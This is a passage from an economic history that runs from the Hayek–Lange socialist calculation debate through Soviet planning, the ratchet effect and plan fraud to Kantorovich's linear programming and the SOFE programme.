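Ten years later, Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned from the size of the calculation to the source of its inputs. A planner's equations start from data about resources, methods and wants, but no single person has all these data. Each person knows a small part, and their beliefs may conflict. Hayek's example was a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers. The shipper needs to know which ship is leaving, from where, and with how much room, but needs no special scientific knowledge.

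Hayek argued that scientific knowledge, which technocrats had assumed was the main thing a government needed, makes up only a small part of the knowledge an economy uses. He granted that well-chosen experts might have the scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. Much of the remaining knowledge cannot reach central planners as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

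Some of this knowledge can't be put into words. In 1935 Hayek described much of an engineer's knowledge as a "technique of thought" for finding solutions when circumstances change. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later called such skills tacit knowledge. For example, a baker may know by feel when dough is ready but be unable to write down a rule that an apprentice could follow.

Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge that only others have. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn, almost all of them without needing to know why tin became scarcer.

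Hayek overstated this when he wrote that the causes of a shortage are of no interest to the user. A canning company deciding whether to refit its factory for aluminum would want to know whether a strike has closed the tin mine for a month or the ore has run out. Businesses spend a lot of money finding out such things. His more modest claim holds up better. Prices get people who have never met to economize on the same material, promptly and in the right direction, and he did not say that they do it perfectly.

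The argument is very strong against a ministry that tries to run every plant from the center, but weaker against Lange's proposal, in which managers keep their local knowledge and act on it. The two sides still disagreed about how quickly and finely a board could set prices, and whether managers would bother to use what they knew. A shipper who fills an empty hold keeps the profit, but a salaried official who does the same may get nothing for it and may be blamed if the cargo is late. Mises thought this difference in incentives settled the matter against public managers. Hayek, in 1935, called it an interesting question and was less sure of the answer.

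Hayek's comparison can also make markets look better than they are. He acknowledged that prices convey information less well when they adjust slowly. Factories sat idle during the Depression despite private ownership and market prices. A fair test would compare planning and markets with the actual faults of both.

### Three information problems

Arguments over planning often conflate three difficulties that Hayek's essays describe. They need separate names because faster computers help much more with some than with others.

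**The computing problem** is that there are too many equations to solve. In 1935 Hayek put their number at hundreds of thousands at least, and wrote that nobody could solve them in a lifetime with the means then available, although planners would need new answers continually. This objection is about the speed of calculation, so faster computers can overcome it. By the 1990s computer scientists were estimating how long it would take to do the calculations for a whole economy.

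**The collection problem** is that the facts exist but do not reach the planner. A faster processor alone does not help. Better instruments and networks help a good deal, since a modern cash register can report every sale as it happens. They help less when the knowledge is hard to record, like a baker's sense of the dough, or when a factory manager has a reason to hide his spare stock.

**The discovery problem** is that some of the facts do not exist until people choose and compete. Hayek noted that a planner who respected consumers' choices would need to know how much of each good consumers would buy at every possible combination of prices. With only ten goods and ten possible prices for each, there are ten billion combinations. A family cannot report these preferences truthfully, because it has never formed them. Similarly, rival firms find out the lowest cost of making a shoe by trying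 to undercut each other.

Even a very fast computer cannot retrieve information that nobody has yet created. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) treats this point as central to Mises's challenge and holds that such information cannot arise without private ownership and free enterprise.

That conclusion goes further than the discovery problem supports. The problem shows that an economy needs experiments, but private owners are not the only people who can run them. Barone expected his ministry to build rival plants on a large scale and close the ones that did badly. A state could also lend capital to competing teams. There are good reasons to doubt that officials would pay for ideas they thought foolish, or shut down projects they had championed themselves, but settling those doubts takes evidence about how real institutions behave.

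### The market as an old computer

Near the end of his life, Lange returned to the debate in a short essay, *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967. He wrote that if he were rewriting his old reply to Hayek, he would simply ask "so what's the trouble?" and put the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. It solves Barone's equations slowly, through real shortages and gluts, and may swing back and forth without ever reaching a solution.

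He also saw a political advantage in the computer. A market finds the right price by trial and error, and each error makes some people richer and others poorer, so those who lose may resist. A computer can try out prices without harming anyone. The final prices would still create winners and losers, however, and they might want to know who had programmed the computer.

This fully answers the computing problem but barely addresses the other two. In the dry district, the board learned that residents would buy 530 crates at $14.50 by charging that price and watching how many they bought. A computer could run all three rounds in an instant only if it already had data on how residents would respond. Lange recognized part of this. He kept the existing markets for consumer goods, wrote that the market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts, and thought that some economic processes would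 remain too complex for any machine.

Lange's argument was stronger for investment. Present prices reflect present supply and demand, and a large investment changes both. For example, people did not want television sets until there was a television industry, so no earlier price could have shown how many factories to build. For such decisions, Lange wanted planners to choose an objective function, such as the growth of national income over a set period, and calculate the corresponding shadow prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had derived similar valuations in 1939.

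Hayek's price system doesn't fully solve this problem, since today's price of tin is a poor guide to its value in twenty years. But a planner also has to guess at future tastes and inventions. A plan that maximizes national income gives the waterfall no weight unless someone adds one, so the planner still faces Neurath's question of how to rank unlike things.

*The Socialist Calculation Debate* recounts that Robert Heilbroner, a prominent American socialist, wrote in The New Yorker in 1990 that "Mises was right". His evidence was the Soviet Union, where official prices had badly misdirected people's work. This is strong evidence against the way Soviet officials set prices, but weaker evidence against Lange's proposal, because his board would have raised prices when goods ran short and Soviet officials did not routinely do so.

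### Efficient prices and fair ones

In 1933 the Cambridge economist Maurice Dobb went further and was willing to give up consumers' freedom of choice if that would make socialism workable. Hayek replied that a dictator who ranks everyone's needs himself does avoid one impossible task, combining people's different priorities into a single scale they all accept. But he still has to decide how to meet those needs, and to revise his plans whenever a machine breaks down or a mine runs out. Imposing an objective by force would therefore leave most of the information problem unsolved.

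Good information does not determine the objective either. When water went from free to 4.5 cents a liter, the number of crates of tomatoes that residents of the dry district wanted to buy fell from 800 to 530. Some of the people who dropped out did not much care for tomatoes, and others could not afford them at the new price. Demand at a given price does not distinguish between these groups, because it includes only what people are both willing and able to buy.

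Hayek's 1945 argument about how a society uses knowledge gives strong reasons not to put one authority in charge of production, but it does not show that people in a market get what they deserve or need. In 1935 he had set justice aside as a matter of individual value judgments, about which he thought reasoned argument was impossible.

Barone suggested that a society willing to help some people at the expense of others should give income directly to the people it wants to help and leave prices equal to costs, because distorting prices takes more from the losers than the winners receive. At the final price, the dry district's board collects $2,475 a week for its water. It could share that money equally or give it all to the poorest families. Each choice would change what people buy and so lead to a different price for water.

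## Soviet production targets and false reports, 1928 to 1991

The Soviet Union began its first five-year plan in 1928, and until 1991 it ran most of its economy without market prices for machines and materials. Unlike Lange's planning board, Soviet officials told managers how much to make and used prices mainly to add up the results.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, chose the priorities. Gosplan, the state planning agency, turned them into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Plans had the force of law, so lying about results was a crime, as Harrison explains in *Forging Success* (2010), a study of accounting fraud based on court and party archives.

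According to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, planners set the key early targets "intuitively", from rough estimates of the resources available. They also had a reason to aim high. Stanislav Strumilin, an economist who helped draft the first plan, said he would rather stand up for fast growth than sit in jail for slow growth.

### How planners balanced the books

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a ledger for one product with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. A balance for steel might look like this (the figures are invented):

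| Sources | Million tons | Uses | Million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 90 | Machinery | 45 |
| Imports | 2 | Construction | 30 |
| Stocks | 3 | Railways | 15 |
| | | Exports and reserves | 10 |
| **Total** | **95** | **Total** | **100** |

Planners had to find another 5 million tons of steel. They could order the steelworks to produce more, give some users less, or assume that factories would use less steel per machine. Each option started an argument with a ministry. Ministries asked for more material than they needed and promised less output than they could deliver. Gosplan knew this, so it cut the requests and raised the targets, which would have left a ministry that gave honest figures worse off than the others.

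Any change to one balance upset others. Suppose that a ton of steel takes a ton of coal to make, and that mining a ton of coal uses up 0.2 tons of steel in rails and machinery. If planners want 100 more tons of steel for tractors, the corrections run as follows:

| Round | Extra steel needed (tons) | Extra coal needed (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All later rounds | 1 | 1 |
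| **Total** | **125** | **125** |

Until the 1960s officials did all this by hand. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said 2016), a data scientist's account that draws on a 1973 study of Soviet planning, reports that officials usually corrected only the targets of direct suppliers. In the example, they would raise the steel and coal targets by 100 tons each. The mines would then need 20 tons of steel that nobody had planned for, and either the mines or the tractor factory would go short.

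Planners also often tracked only the 10,000 or so most important of the economy's hundreds of thousands of products. If a tracked product depended on an untracked part, nobody at the center saw a shortage of that part coming, and factories could stand idle for months.

### Tons, meters and rubles

The unit used for a target affected what factories made. Planners balanced steel tubes by the total tonnage of a few broad classes, although tubes came in thousands of types. Tube works therefore favored thick tubes, and according to Said, thin ones were always in short supply.

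To see why a different unit would not have solved this, suppose that a mill can make either of these in a week:

| Product | Tons | Meters | Value at official prices (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick tube | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Thin tube | 40 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The mill's manager can meet a target in tons more easily by making thick tube, and a target in meters by making thin tube. A target in rubles could lead the mill to make the tube customers needed if prices rose for goods in short supply, as in Lange's scheme. But Soviet officials fixed prices for years at a time, so this mill would keep making thick tube however many customers were waiting for thin tube.

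The Soviet press printed many such cases. In 1959 the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured output in tons. Mills with targets in linear meters had a reason to weave narrow cloth. Transport managers with targets in ton-kilometers, which multiply weight by distance, did best by hauling heavy goods long distances. The most famous example is a satirical cartoon in the magazine *Krokodil*, in which a factory meets its entire target for nails with one gigantic nail. There is no good evidence that any factory did this, though people sometimes retell it as history.

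These are instances of Goodhart's law, and in most of them nobody lied. The tubes, the cloth and the ton-kilometers were all real.

Targets in rubles also counted some materials more than once, because gross output included the full value of whatever left each factory. If a steelworks sells 60 rubles' worth of steel to a plant that makes a 100-ruble plow, gross output is 160 rubles. If the two merge, gross output falls to 100 rubles, though they still make one plow.

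Planners also needed prices that stayed the same from year to year. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* describes how they used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" from 1928 to 1950. A tractor designed in 1935 had no 1926 price, so somebody had to invent one, and the factory gained if it was high. Officials recorded the higher prices as growth. A declassified CIA assessment treats new-product pricing as a serious source of hidden inflation in later Soviet statistics as well, especially for machinery.

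### Why a good year could hurt a manager

Planners based each year's targets on the previous year's results, so a manager who did well one year faced a harder target the next. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose that a factory has a target of 100 units and could make 120. The manager earns 10 rubles for each unit above target. Each unit above 100 also costs him effort and trouble that he would pay 3 rubles to avoid. Every year planners raise the target by half of the previous year's surplus. If he always produces 120, this happens:

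| Year | Target | Bonus (rubles) | Cost of effort (rubles) | Net gain (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 115 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 4 | 117.5 | 25 | 60 | −35 |

By the seventh year his losses exceed his gains, and he is still working at full capacity. If he had produced 100 every year, he would have broken even and kept his spare capacity for emergencies. A manager who expects to move on after two years should instead produce 120, collect his 180 rubles and leave his successor a target of 115.

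Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled this choice as a problem stretching over many periods. In a simple version, the manager gets a bonus *b* for each unit above target, planners add a share *λ* of any surplus to the next target, and the manager discounts future income at a rate *r* per year. An extra unit today earns *b* at once but reduces his bonuses in every later year, by amounts that gradually shrink. Adding these up, the unit is worth only

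*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

to him. Holding back pays if the effort of making the unit costs more than this. With a bonus of 10 rubles, a discount rate of 10 percent and a *λ* of one half, the extra unit is worth about 1.67 rubles. It costs 3, so he does not make it, although he gladly would if targets stayed put. If it cost him nothing he would still make it, because 1.67 rubles is better than none. The ratchet alone does not make hiding pay in this model. It cuts the reward for output so far that quite small costs can outweigh it.

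Real managers had another reason for caution. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s, found that a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point usually lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his salary. If his target was close to full capacity, he would lose the bonus whenever a delivery came late.

In Weitzman's model planners follow a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, let planners choose freely after seeing the results. The planner does not know at first whether a firm is efficient. Because he cannot commit to ignoring what he learns, he sets terms that leave an efficient firm no surplus once he identifies it. An efficient firm therefore compares what it would lose now by passing for an inefficient one with the discounted profit it could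 make later if the planner remained unsure. It always conceals its efficiency when the loss is no larger than that gain, sometimes conceals it when the loss is somewhat larger, and tells the truth when the loss is larger still. A higher bonus today generally increases what the firm loses by concealing, but the planner has to pay for it.

Capitalist firms face the same problem, for instance when they install new machines and need to learn how fast workers can run them (Bhaskar 2014). But the problem may not be inevitable. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, reports that firms raised targets after a good year, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier to meet. Employers who want to keep good managers can apparently limit how far they use what they learn to raise targets.

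### A bonus for honest targets

Soviet planners knew about the problem and tried to fix it. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise propose its own target, with a bonus that depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out how the scheme was supposed to function.

Planners start with a tentative target, say 100 units with a bonus of 1,000 rubles. The enterprise may change the target, and the planned bonus rises by 10 rubles for each unit it adds. At the end of the year it receives 6 rubles for each unit above its chosen target and loses 14 for each unit below. A manager who knows he can make 120 units has these choices:

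| Target he announces | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Bonus received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +120 | 1,120 |
| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 130 | 1,300 | −140 | 1,160 |

The manager does best by telling the truth whenever a unit he promised earns him more than a unit above the target, and a unit he falls short costs him more than either earns. If he is unsure how much he will produce, he does best under these particular rates to name a target he has an even chance of reaching.

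The design was clever and shows that a planner can sometimes buy honest information. But Weitzman pointed out that it dealt properly only with lies about the current year, because planners still looked at recent performance when they set the next targets. They were supposed to keep the terms fixed for five years, which would have weakened the ratchet, but he was unsure that they did. He also noted reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the system, and that planners were uncertain how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed.

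### What the archives show about fraud

Managers could safely hide capacity because planners could not see it. Reporting output that did not exist was riskier, and Soviet emigrants generally told Western interviewers that lying was common but large lies were rare. Harrison tested their account against two sets of records that the Soviet state had never meant to publish.

The first group of cases came from a crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. The crackdown led to 160 trials, and the archive contains summaries of 59. The second group came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Its files from 1943 to 1962 include 101 complaints of plan fraud, of which investigators upheld 88. Where the records give a figure, the average fraud covered 25 percent of the plan in the court cases and 22 percent in the party cases.

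These averages show that large frauds happened, but they do not describe a typical factory, because only 39 cases include the figure and officials probably singled out the most serious offenses. Harrison infers from this that many more large frauds went undetected and that petty fraud was far more common still. This is plausible, but his data cannot confirm it directly. Managers who made false claims seldom reported exceeding the plan by much. In the 16 cases that give the reported result, the median was 100.9 percent of the plan.

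Many frauds needed the buyer's help, because the buyer knew whether the goods had arrived. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in western Ukraine, did not have enough potatoes to send the industrial east what they owed. They met the managers of the local collective farms and wrote receipts for 2,000 tons of nonexistent potatoes, which the farms would supposedly store until spring. The state buying office paid 340 rubles a ton. In spring the farms "bought back" the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. On paper, the farms had met their target and the buying office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the eastern cities went without the potatoes.

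In Krasnyi Kholm, north of Moscow, officials sent farm agents to buy dairy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, then delivered the products to the state as new production. In the last days of 1960, officials in Cheliabinsk, a city in the Urals, accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though the buildings lacked plaster and water and some had no roof. City officials had collected large bonuses for such results in earlier years. The residents protested, and the provincial party leaders defended the people responsible.

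The biggest scandal began with Khrushchev's unattainable target of matching American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising annual deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, party chief of the Riazan region, promised huge increases, and other regions copied him. Farms slaughtered breeding stock and even horses, and counted the same meat several times as it passed between provinces. When the scheme collapsed, Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that the false reports may have been better for consumers than honest compliance, which would have meant killing even more of the herds.

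Party investigators could have stopped much of this but seldom punished anyone severely. They settled four out of five proven cases with a transfer, a reprimand or less. Experienced managers were scarce, and regional party bosses often joined in because they needed good results as badly as the managers did. Whistleblowers could expect their bosses and colleagues to retaliate. The leadership occasionally lost patience, and in the 1946 campaign courts imposed long sentences and, in four cases, death.

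Harrison's records stop before the cotton affair in Uzbekistan, the largest known case. Moscow pressed the republic for bigger harvests, and Sharaf Rashidov, its party leader from 1959 until he died in 1983, kept promising them. Investigators later estimated that officials had invented more than four million tons of cotton between 1978 and 1983. Farms reported it, processing plants signed for it, and textile mills elsewhere took bribes to record deliveries that never came. The state paid for the missing cotton, and some of the money went to higher officials. In 1988 a court convicted Yuri Churbanov, the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, of taking bribes. These figures deserve more caution than Harrison's, because prosecutors put suspects under heavy pressure to confess. Many Uzbeks also thought that Moscow was punishing them for a system it had built.

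### Growth, victory and slowdown

The same system turned a mostly rural country into an industrial power within about a decade and then helped it defeat Germany. In the second half of 1941, Soviet officials moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of the invaders' reach. In 1942, the country built roughly four times as many tanks as Germany.

War suited this kind of planning. The government had few priorities and everyone knew what they were, so a shortage of steel meant that civilians went without. Tanks are also easier to count and inspect than the output of a whole consumer economy, and the army kept its own inspectors in the factories who could refuse bad work. Harrison's files fit this picture. In nearly all the wartime cases, managers had reported goods as finished before they were, then delivered them late. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, for example, told Moscow that it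 had met its August 1943 plan on time but did not finish until September 15. The schemes built on goods that never existed appear in the files only after the war.

Economic historians disagree about how fast the Soviet economy grew. According to official statistics, national income in 1985 was about ninety times its 1928 level, which implies growth of more than 8 percent a year. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin estimated that it had grown six or seven times over, or a little over 3 percent a year. The CIA tracked a sample of goods in physical units, combined them at fixed prices, and also got lower growth rates than the official ones.

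Fraud probably explains less of this gap than hidden inflation, which added a little to reported growth every year. In 1956 the British economist Alec Nove argued that if managers cheat equally every year, the lies inflate reported output but not its growth rate. If real output rises from 100 to 110 and managers add 5 percent each year, reported output rises from 105 to 115.5, which is still a rise of 10 percent. Harrison found that cheating came in waves, so figures for particular years may be badly wrong, but he thinks it is unlikely to have distorted long-run growth rates.

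A second dispute is over how much credit planning deserves. Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), ranked the Soviet Union among the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. He argued that output targets and easy credit led factories to hire peasants whom profit-seeking firms would have left underemployed on the land. Anton Cheremukhin and three other economists replied in 2013 that, by their estimate, Russia would have done better without Stalin's policies. The comparison depends largely on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. Any account of success also has to include the famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed at least five million people after the state took over farming and seized grain.

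The slowdown in growth is less disputed. Western estimates put growth above 5 percent a year in the 1950s and near 2 percent by the early 1980s. Allen argues that the supply of spare rural labor ran out and planners then wasted investment on old factories and costly Siberian resources. Other economists stress that Soviet industry was poor at replacing workers with machines. Said adds that neither planners nor factories had much incentive to invent new products, so the country kept expanding steel and cement while Western economies moved into plastics and electronics. Each of these accounts implies that planners were better at expanding existing kinds of production than at deciding what to change.

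To decide that, they needed to know which factories had spare capacity and which goods people lacked. They got most of this information from managers and regional officials whose bonuses and careers depended on what they reported. Faster calculation could have carried the corrections for steel and coal through every round. But a computer given the Ovruch accounts would have recorded 2,000 tons of potatoes as sold, and nothing in those accounts would have shown that more were needed.

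## Linear programming and computer networks for the Soviet plan, 1939 to 1985

In 1938, while Gosplan's officials balanced steel and coal by hand, engineers from the Plywood Trust took a planning problem to Leonid Kantorovich, a 26-year-old professor of mathematics in Leningrad. They had eight machines for peeling logs into veneer and five kinds of wood, and each machine handled some kinds faster than others. Their output had to be 10 percent the first kind, 12 percent the second, 28 percent the third, 36 percent the fourth and 14 percent the fifth. They wanted to divide the work among the machines to produce as much as possible in those proportions.

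Standard mathematics could solve this only in principle. By Kantorovich's estimate, it meant solving about a billion sets of equations and comparing the results. He found a method that took five or six hours with pencil and paper. It raised output by 5 percent over giving every machine the same mix of work, without any new equipment. In 1939 he published it in a booklet with a print run of a thousand copies, later translated as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960). George Dantzig independently developed linear programming eight years later.

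### Prices in a machine shop

Kantorovich explained his idea with an invented workshop that makes an item from two parts, one of each. Three kinds of machine can make either part:

| Machines | Part A per day, if they make only A | Part B per day, if they make only B | Part B given up for each part A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three milling machines | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| Three turret lathes | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
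| One automatic lathe | 30 | 80 | 2.67 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the shop finishes 77 items a day. It can finish 86 if it divides the work differently. The turret lathes lose the least output of part B for each part A they make, so they should make only A. The automatic lathe loses the most, so it should make only B. The milling machines split their time between the two so that the shop makes equal numbers of each.

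Because the milling machines make both parts, they set the exchange rate at two B for one A. A foreman who knew this rate could assign the other machines immediately. The turret lathes should make A, since their 60 A are worth 120 B and they could make only 90 B instead, and the automatic lathe should make B, since it can make 80 B and its 30 A would be worth only 60 B.

Kantorovich called such numbers resolving multipliers. For problems with more parts and machines, he guessed the multipliers, gave each machine the work worth most at those values, and checked which part was in shortest supply. He then raised that part's multiplier and tried again. Lange's planning board was supposed to find its prices in much the same way, but Kantorovich could do it on paper, before any actual shortages occurred.

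The booklet applied the method to cutting boards with less waste, matching fuels to boilers, routing freight and deciding which fields should grow barley and which wheat. Kantorovich also answered objections he had heard, including that the data were often rough. He replied that a person who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but a person who picks the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 will hardly go wrong overall. This is a good answer when the errors are random, but it fails when most of them are in the same direction, as they were in the figures ministries gave Gosplan.

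Another objection was that official procedures would get in the way, because the authorities had already allotted materials and machines for the quarter. Kantorovich answered that once people recognized the gain to the economy, "there is no doubt that such changes will be made", but his experience over much of the next forty years showed otherwise.

### How the weights determine the prices

The workshop had only one product. With two, planners have to say how much each is worth. Suppose that they have 100 tons of steel and 80 months of labor. A batch of tools takes 2 tons of steel and 1 month of labor, and a batch of pans takes 1 ton and 1 month. The planners score each batch of tools at 3 points and each batch of pans at 2. If *x* is the number of batches of tools and *y* the number of batches of pans, their problem is:

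maximize 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (steel) and *x* + *y* ≤ 80 (labor), with neither *x* nor *y* below zero

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area. Since the score and the limits are all weighted sums, at least one of the area's corners is always a best plan, so it is enough to compare the four corners:

| Tools (*x*) | Pans (*y*) | Steel used | Labor used | Score with weights 3 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 2 |
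|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 | **180** | 140 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | **160** |

With weights of 3 for tools and 2 for pans, the best plan is 20 batches of tools and 60 of pans, which scores 180. One more ton of steel would let the planners make 21 and 59, and one more month of labor would let them make 19 and 62. Either change raises the score to 181, so each resource has a shadow price of 1. At these prices, a batch of tools uses resources worth 3 points and earns 3 points, and a batch of pans uses 2 and earns 2.

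Now suppose other planners give less weight to industry and more to kitchen goods, scoring tools at 1 and pans at 2. The best plan is then to make 80 batches of pans and no tools. This leaves 20 tons of steel unused, so another ton would add nothing to the score, and the shadow price of steel falls to 0. Another month of labor would produce another batch of pans, so the shadow price of labor rises to 2.

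The new prices would change decisions in every workshop. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make a batch of pans with half a ton of steel and 1.2 months of labor. At the first set of prices, the new method costs 1.7 points for a batch worth 2, so the factory should adopt it, but at the second set it costs 2.4 points, so the factory should reject it.

Kantorovich called shadow prices "objectively determined valuations" in *The Best Use of Economic Resources*, which he wrote in 1942 and published in 1959. They are objective in that any two people who start from the same weights and limits and calculate correctly will agree on them, apart from ties. But planners cannot use them to decide whether a batch of tools should count for 3 points or 1.

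### The given assortment

In the same book, Kantorovich gave planners a way to avoid weights. They would fix the proportions in which they wanted goods, which he called the given assortment, and then maximize the number of complete sets. The plywood calculation had worked this way.

Planners in the example can fix the proportions of tools and pans in the same way. If they want two batches of tools for every batch of pans, they can make at most 40 batches of tools and 20 of pans. This uses all the steel and leaves 20 months of labor idle, so labor has a shadow price of 0. If they want four batches of pans for every batch of tools, they can make at most 16 batches of tools and 64 of pans. This uses all the labor and leaves 4 tons of steel over, so steel has a shadow price of 0. The proportions they choose determine which resource is scarce, just as the weights did.

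Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, makes this criticism in general terms. Fixing the assortment only moves the choice of values to an earlier step, because somebody has to decide how many diapers the country should make for each towel. He is right about a national economy, where the planner has no higher authority to set the proportions. But fixing the assortment makes good sense in a workshop, where the product's design determines how many of each part it needs, and in a plywood trust, which gets its proportions from a higher authority.

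Shalizi then considers who might choose the plan. Voters could not compare plans that cover millions of goods. They could at most vote on summaries, such as more housing and less heavy industry, even leaving aside the paradoxes of combining votes that the economist Kenneth Arrow analyzed in 1951. Officials would then have to fill in the details, and choosing between kinds of housing also means choosing between values. A dictator would do no better, since one person has no real preferences about most ball bearings and brown shoes either. Shalizi admits he cannot prove that the problem is insoluble, but he knows of no institution that has solved it.

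He adds that people could unanimously approve a plan, see officials carry it out perfectly, and still dislike the result, because they had been guessing at what they would want. They would then need a way to show their dislike. In a market they do this by not buying the goods, and the technocrats' energy certificates had a similar purpose. A plan that is optimal when officials adopt it has no such mechanism unless somebody adds one.

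### Gosplan says no, three times

In the spring of 1939 Kantorovich lectured on his method in Leningrad and met the objection that in the West, mathematical economics was a tool of the defenders of capitalism. In 1942 he wrote a longer account of how to plan the whole economy, and a well-connected friend, the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, sent it to Gosplan. Kantorovich recalled that when officials discussed it, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him that "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, also talked about an optimum. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, who ran the state's statistical agency, wrote that Gosplan could not use the proposals. Kantorovich became depressed and dropped the subject, which friends had warned him was dangerous to pursue. He later did calculations for the atomic bomb.

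He tried again soon after Stalin died. In July 1954, the vice rector of Leningrad University wrote to the premier, Georgy Malenkov, that Kantorovich's methods would increase national output by at least 50 to 70 percent. The booklet gave little support for this, since its examples showed gains of roughly 5 to 14 percent in single workshops and building sites. Starovsky and a Gosplan economist objected that the method put a value on land, machines and materials, while in Marx's theory only labor creates value. They also said that planning the whole economy this way would take far more information and calculation than anybody could manage, as Hayek had argued in the West. They were willing to let local authorities use the method for cutting materials and routing freight.

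They had read the mathematics correctly on the first point. In the example above, steel also has a shadow price, and labor is only one of the resources. Kantorovich tried to reconcile his work with Marx's by proving that in an optimal plan, the value of each good is proportional to the labor it requires. Shalizi points out that the same proof works for any other input. In the example, a batch of tools is worth three months of labor and also three tons of steel, so a steel theory of value would work equally well. Shalizi finds it hard to believe that such a good mathematician failed to notice this. Colleagues who knew Kantorovich well couldn't tell whether he meant the argument seriously.

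Kantorovich then turned from officials to academics. One economics journal accepted his article, destroyed the proofs at least twice, and eventually printed a shortened version. But he had strong allies among mathematicians, whose standing had risen with the bomb and Sputnik. In April 1960 he and the economist Vasily Nemchinov held a conference on mathematics in economics that drew more than 600 people. Andrei Kolmogorov, the most eminent Soviet mathematician, told them not to worry if socialist formulas looked like Western ones, because all problems of this type use the same mathematics. Kantorovich was less diplomatic, saying people had tried to put some economists' writings into a form a computer could use, and after they poured off the "water" there was either nothing left or one big question mark.

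The older economists opposed giving Kantorovich the Lenin Prize, the highest honor in Soviet science, and the committee rejected him in 1960 and again in 1963. His supporters and opponents wrote to newspapers and to the committee. He won the prize in 1965, jointly with Nemchinov and Viktor Novozhilov, an economist who had developed similar ideas. In 1975 he shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with the American economist Tjalling Koopmans, who had written to him in 1956 that his work had largely anticipated the American research.

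### A programme for the whole economy

By then mathematical economics had its own institute, the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, founded by the Academy of Sciences in 1963. Its main program was the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy, known by its Russian initials as SOFE. Aron Katsenelinboigen worked on SOFE before emigrating to the United States. His *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986), a retrospective written twenty-five years after Kantorovich's book appeared, explains that the researchers modeled the economy as one huge optimization problem and split it up to match the levels of the Soviet hierarchy.

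Under SOFE, the national objective was to maximize people's satisfaction. Each level would calculate prices for the level below. A ministry or factory would then try to maximize its profit at those prices, which would also serve the national objective if the prices were right. Like Lange's scheme, SOFE let managers act on their local knowledge. Katsenelinboigen insists that it was still planning, because the center would calculate the prices instead of leaving them to a market.

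If the model was strictly linear, managers could not have worked out from prices alone how much to produce. With steel and labor priced at 1 each, tools and pans both break even, so a manager has no reason to prefer 20 batches of tools to 10 or 50. Planners would have had to send quantities as well, or use a model in which the cost of each batch rises with output.

A more basic weakness was that the models assumed factories would report their capacity fully and accurately, although managers had good reasons to hide it. During the 1970s researchers began to accept that they had to design a system that rewarded managers for reporting honestly. A group under Alexander Lerner at the Institute of Control Problems worked on this, but the institute dismissed Lerner after he asked to emigrate to Israel, and the work made little further progress.

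The objective, "people's satisfaction", was also too vague to determine how to weigh a pensioner's heating against a student's books. The researchers wrote a good deal about social utility, but there was no public procedure for deciding what counted as social utility, so in practice the party leadership would have decided.

Katsenelinboigen thinks this was part of the appeal. Market reforms would have weakened the party's power to appoint managers, and with it the income that officials made from appointments. Mathematics and computers seemed to offer a more efficient economy under the same rulers. Liberal critics in the 1960s called the project a technocratic utopia and an attempt to build a golden cage. Katsenelinboigen accepts much of this criticism but argues that a reformed economy would also have needed people trained in these methods.

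### Local use

Soviet planners used linear programming mostly for separate jobs. It helped them lay out pipelines and railways when the country began to exploit its new oil fields. The state supply agency commissioned an automated management system for the steel industry. Kantorovich's admirers count the system among his successes, although its effect on productivity is unclear. Kantorovich thought the Moscow institute promised too much. After moving back to Moscow in 1971, he worked mainly on transport and the introduction of new technology.

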